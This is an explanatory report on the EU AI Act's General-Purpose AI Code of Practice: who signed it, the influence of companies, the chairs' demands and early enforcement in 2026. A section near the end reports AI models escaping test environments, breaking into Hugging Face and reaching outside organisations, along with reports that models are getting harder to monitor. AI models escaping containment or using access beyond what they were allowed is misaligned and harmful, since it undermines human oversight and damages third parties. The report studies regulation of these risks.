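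xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. This is good evidence against treating every complaint about the Code as a complaint about its safety rules, since xAI accepted those and left the rest.

Developers also expected signing to bring less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission still questioned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents in November 2026.

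Companies that already had safety frameworks also faced fairly little extra work. Caroli and Uuk point out that even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, acknowledged in early 2025 that the Code largely matched industry best practice. This makes it harder to argue that the chapter demands something wholly new, although documenting existing practices for a regulator still takes work.

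### The signatories in late 2026

In September 2026, the European Commission's regularly updated page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately, and Meta was still absent. The total was slightly lower than the about 26 initial signatories Euronews reported on 1 August 2025.

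The number of signatures is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter. Most of the 21 companies probably don't have a model with systemic risk, so signing the chapter doesn't require them to do anything.

OpenAI's position had changed little after a year. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's new Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit the Code and other laws. OpenAI still wanted rules to be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

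### The chairs' reply on burden

The chairs mainly answered complaints about cost by saying that the chapter should apply only to the 5 to 15 providers they had written it for. In their July 2025 statement, they said they had repeatedly told the AI Office that they were assuming this limit.

To avoid covering smaller developers, they asked the Commission to update the Act's compute threshold and give companies a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. They also suggested considering thresholds based on measures other than compute, such as what a model can do.

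The chapter lets smaller companies put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

Limiting the chapter to 5 to 15 companies is a good answer to the fear that it will crush European start-ups, provided the Commission keeps the threshold up to date. It does little to answer objections from Meta or Google, which would be covered under any sensible threshold. To answer those, the chairs have to argue that the most advanced models are risky enough to justify the work.

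### Did companies have too much influence?

Others thought that companies had already weakened the Code, even as companies complained that it was too strict. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, warned that the influence of large US technology companies could make the Code a meaningless document that only legitimised what they already did (Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*).

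The most serious charge came from Paul Nemitz, a retired Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. They wrote on 30 June 2025 that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies, and that only these companies had seen the latest version of the text. They didn't name the companies or date the meetings, so their account is hard to check.

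Caroli and Uuk support part of it. They describe workshops for model providers only, where companies could talk frankly with the drafters about which measures were feasible. They thought the workshops were understandable, because companies would have to implement the measures, but pointed out that civil society got nothing similar. Uuk was well placed to know, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting, though the institute also campaigns for stronger AI rules.

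The changes between drafts fit the charge, but they don't prove it. Companies got less rigid staffing rules, fewer reports and looser credentials, all of which the lobby papers had asked for. But companies could make these requests in their written comments, as everybody else could, and some of the requests were sensible. The companies also lost on important points. The chairs kept outside testing and harmful manipulation, and in July they made companies consider fundamental rights again. **Companies clearly influenced the text, but they didn't control it.**

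The chairs didn't answer the charge directly in their July statement. They wrote that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced "difficult trade-offs". The Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draft a code, so separate workshops are defensible. Showing the latest text only to a few companies would be much harder to defend, because others couldn't object to changes they hadn't seen.

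Nemitz and Oueslati also thought some people in the EU had come to judge the Code by how many big companies would sign it. This gave companies a reason to threaten not to sign. The Commission went ahead without Meta, which suggests the threat had limits. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

According to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others have joined a taskforce for signatories, led by the AI Office. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026 to coordinate guidance on applying the Code.

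## What did the chairs say the Code needed, and has it happened?

Besides a narrow scope, the chairs asked the Commission for regular updates, a channel for whistleblowers, a much larger staff, a foresight unit and more international work. By December 2026 the Commission had set up the whistleblower channel and made some progress on updates, foresight and diplomacy. But its AI safety unit had about 40 people, and the chairs had wanted 100.

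The chairs set out their demands in a joint statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. They also wrote that they had faced "challenging legal constraints", but did not name any. They argued that the chapter was only part of a wider regime, which would succeed only if the Commission did several other things.

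Samwald's only individual statement about the finished chapter seems to be in a press release from MedUni Vienna (2025), issued a month after publication. He expected the rules to become a basis for international agreements and said his next challenge was to "massively accelerate" the development of safe frontier AI in Europe. He didn't answer the critics or repeat the demands in the joint statement.

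### Was it better than what companies already did?

In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos compared the chapter with the safety policies that companies had written for themselves by July 2025. He found that no company's policy fully covered the four systemic risks the chapter specifies. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Most companies only compared test results with capability thresholds and didn't produce the risk scenarios and estimates that the chapter requires.

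Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, an organisation that advises governments and companies on AI risk, reached a similar view in a talk the next month. Companies had been "cherry picking" practices, according to Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, so that no company was ahead of the others on everything. He took two of his examples from Anthropic, whose policy he considered the best overall:

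- Anthropic's policy allowed temporary safeguards if a model reached a risk threshold before the permanent ones were ready. Campos read the chapter as ruling this out, because a company may not release a model whose risks are unacceptable.
- Anthropic had removed insider threats from one of its security levels ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. The chapter requires companies to defend against insiders as well as outside attackers.

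These two assessments are not fully independent, because Papadatos had given feedback on the Code and thanked Campos for comments on his article. Both men assessed the Code before any company had applied it. Campos guessed that companies would have to meet about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026, but outsiders can't easily check this, because most of the paperwork goes only to the AI Office.

In *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), Chatham House instead valued the Code because its drafters had clarified the Act's duties and given other governments an example of how to write such rules with many participants. It wanted the AI Office and the drafters to publish a frank account of the process, including how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies.

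### What the Commission has done since

The chairs wanted the Commission to publish a plan for updating the chapter, with regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", and emergency changes in very rare cases. On a two-year timetable, the first review would be due in July 2027, so it isn't late. In autumn 2026, researchers were still discussing a revised Code as something for the future.

The AI Office has done more on another of the chairs' requests, which was for continuing guidance on how to comply. Its taskforce of Signatories met on 27 March 2026 and again on 17 July. At the July meeting, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office explained how companies can study the way people use a model as part of their monitoring after release. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis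 of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It includes a detailed checklist for dividing up those responsibilities.

Whistleblowing is where the Commission came closest to giving the chairs what they wanted. At the end of November 2025, it launched a reporting tool open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The chairs had asked for anonymous communication, and the tool lets people stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). But legal protection for the tool's users began only in August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*), so for the first eight months, anyone who used it and was found out risked retaliation from their employer.

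Staffing is the clearest failure. The chairs backed an earlier proposal by a group of AI experts for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. They also wanted the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own head-hunters, paid technical staff well above normal government rates and hired quickly. When the enforcement powers began, the unit that would use them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

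Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei said the AI Office already had the legal powers but needed political backing, resources and technical expertise.

The chairs also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow what was happening at the frontier of AI. That has changed at least partly. In November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of recent developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. According to Uuk, the review covered what models can do, recent incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission doesn't seem to have created the separate foresight unit, with its own technical specialists, that the chairs had in mind.

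The chairs thought companies' reports would give the AI Office information few other regulators had, which it could use in international talks. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has pursued an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation, and there is no global agreement yet. The EU has become more active, but the public record doesn't show whether the companies' reports have helped.

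### OpenAI, Anthropic and the first test

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it recalled. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Papadatos had doubted that such fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

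By then the first incidents had happened. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. The Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Hugging Face, which had dismissed loss of control as close to science fiction a year earlier, was broken into in July by two OpenAI models that got out of a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software.

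Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Google reported a similar case involving its Gemini model in September.

The Commission first responded with formal requests for information, which it had sent to more than 30 providers by September. They mainly covered security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

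According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

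In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after the powers began, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

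### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

One likely reason for caution is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On that view, it's unclear what the AI Office can do about an unreleased model, even one that has broken into someone else's computers.

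The Commission, however, told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act partly supports this reading, because a company must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while still developing it. But legislators stated that duty expressly, and a company's lawyers could argue that legislators would have done the same for the other duties if they had wanted those to start so early.

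The chapter is much clearer. In its first recital, Signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this when they signed.

This gives some support to Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act. If the sceptical lawyers are right, Signatories to the chapter commit to care during testing that the Act doesn't require, whereas on the Commission's reading the chapter only spells out a duty Meta already has. The practical difference for a Signatory may be smaller than it sounds, because the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking a voluntary code.

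The Commission may not need to win the whole argument. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested checking whether the two companies had kept their promises under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Pandit's approach seems more promising, because a company would struggle to show that it had properly assessed the risk of losing control of a model it sells if it had ignored the escape of a similar model in testing.

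Stan reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for testing before release would be much harder to use. According to KIberblick, the Commission has declined to say which versions were available in the EU. OpenAI may well also argue in its defence that the break-in happened in July, shortly before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

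Winning this argument would still leave a gap that Papadatos pointed out in 2025. As he read them, neither the Act nor the chapter covers a model that a company builds purely for its own research and never puts on the market. He considered such models a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

### How much the chapter leaves to companies

The most common criticism of the chapter itself in 2026 was that companies decide too much for themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. GovAI is a research organisation where the vice-chair Markus Anderljung works.

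Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. They also pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access to a model. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model would help somebody cause biological harm, and a specific response for each capability threshold. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code.

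Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that companies can present value judgements as technical results. For example, when OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused a task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task if it had not refused.

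That was a cautious choice, because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. Another company could make the opposite choice, and the Code wouldn't require either company to say that it had made a choice. Martino Lena wants the next revision to include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points where such judgements arise. Companies would have to explain their decision at each point, but the AI Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

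Some companies' policies contain a more worrying kind of discretion: a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors have already released unsafe ones. The taskforce discussed these clauses in July. Uuk reports that the AI Office told Signatories they could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. Guidance like this can limit companies' discretion without a new Code, although the AI Office did not rule the clauses out.

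The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, wrote an open letter to the EU's national leaders that focused on verification. According to Uuk, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

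The chairs have a reasonable defence. Papadatos compared AI with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He wanted AI rules to move towards explicit limits like this, but accepted that methods for managing AI risk were too immature to set them for every risk. If regulators can't yet set the limits, companies have to propose their own, and somebody has to check their reasoning. A safety unit of about 40 people can check only so much, so GovAI's standard formats would be useful because they would save the AI Office work on every report.
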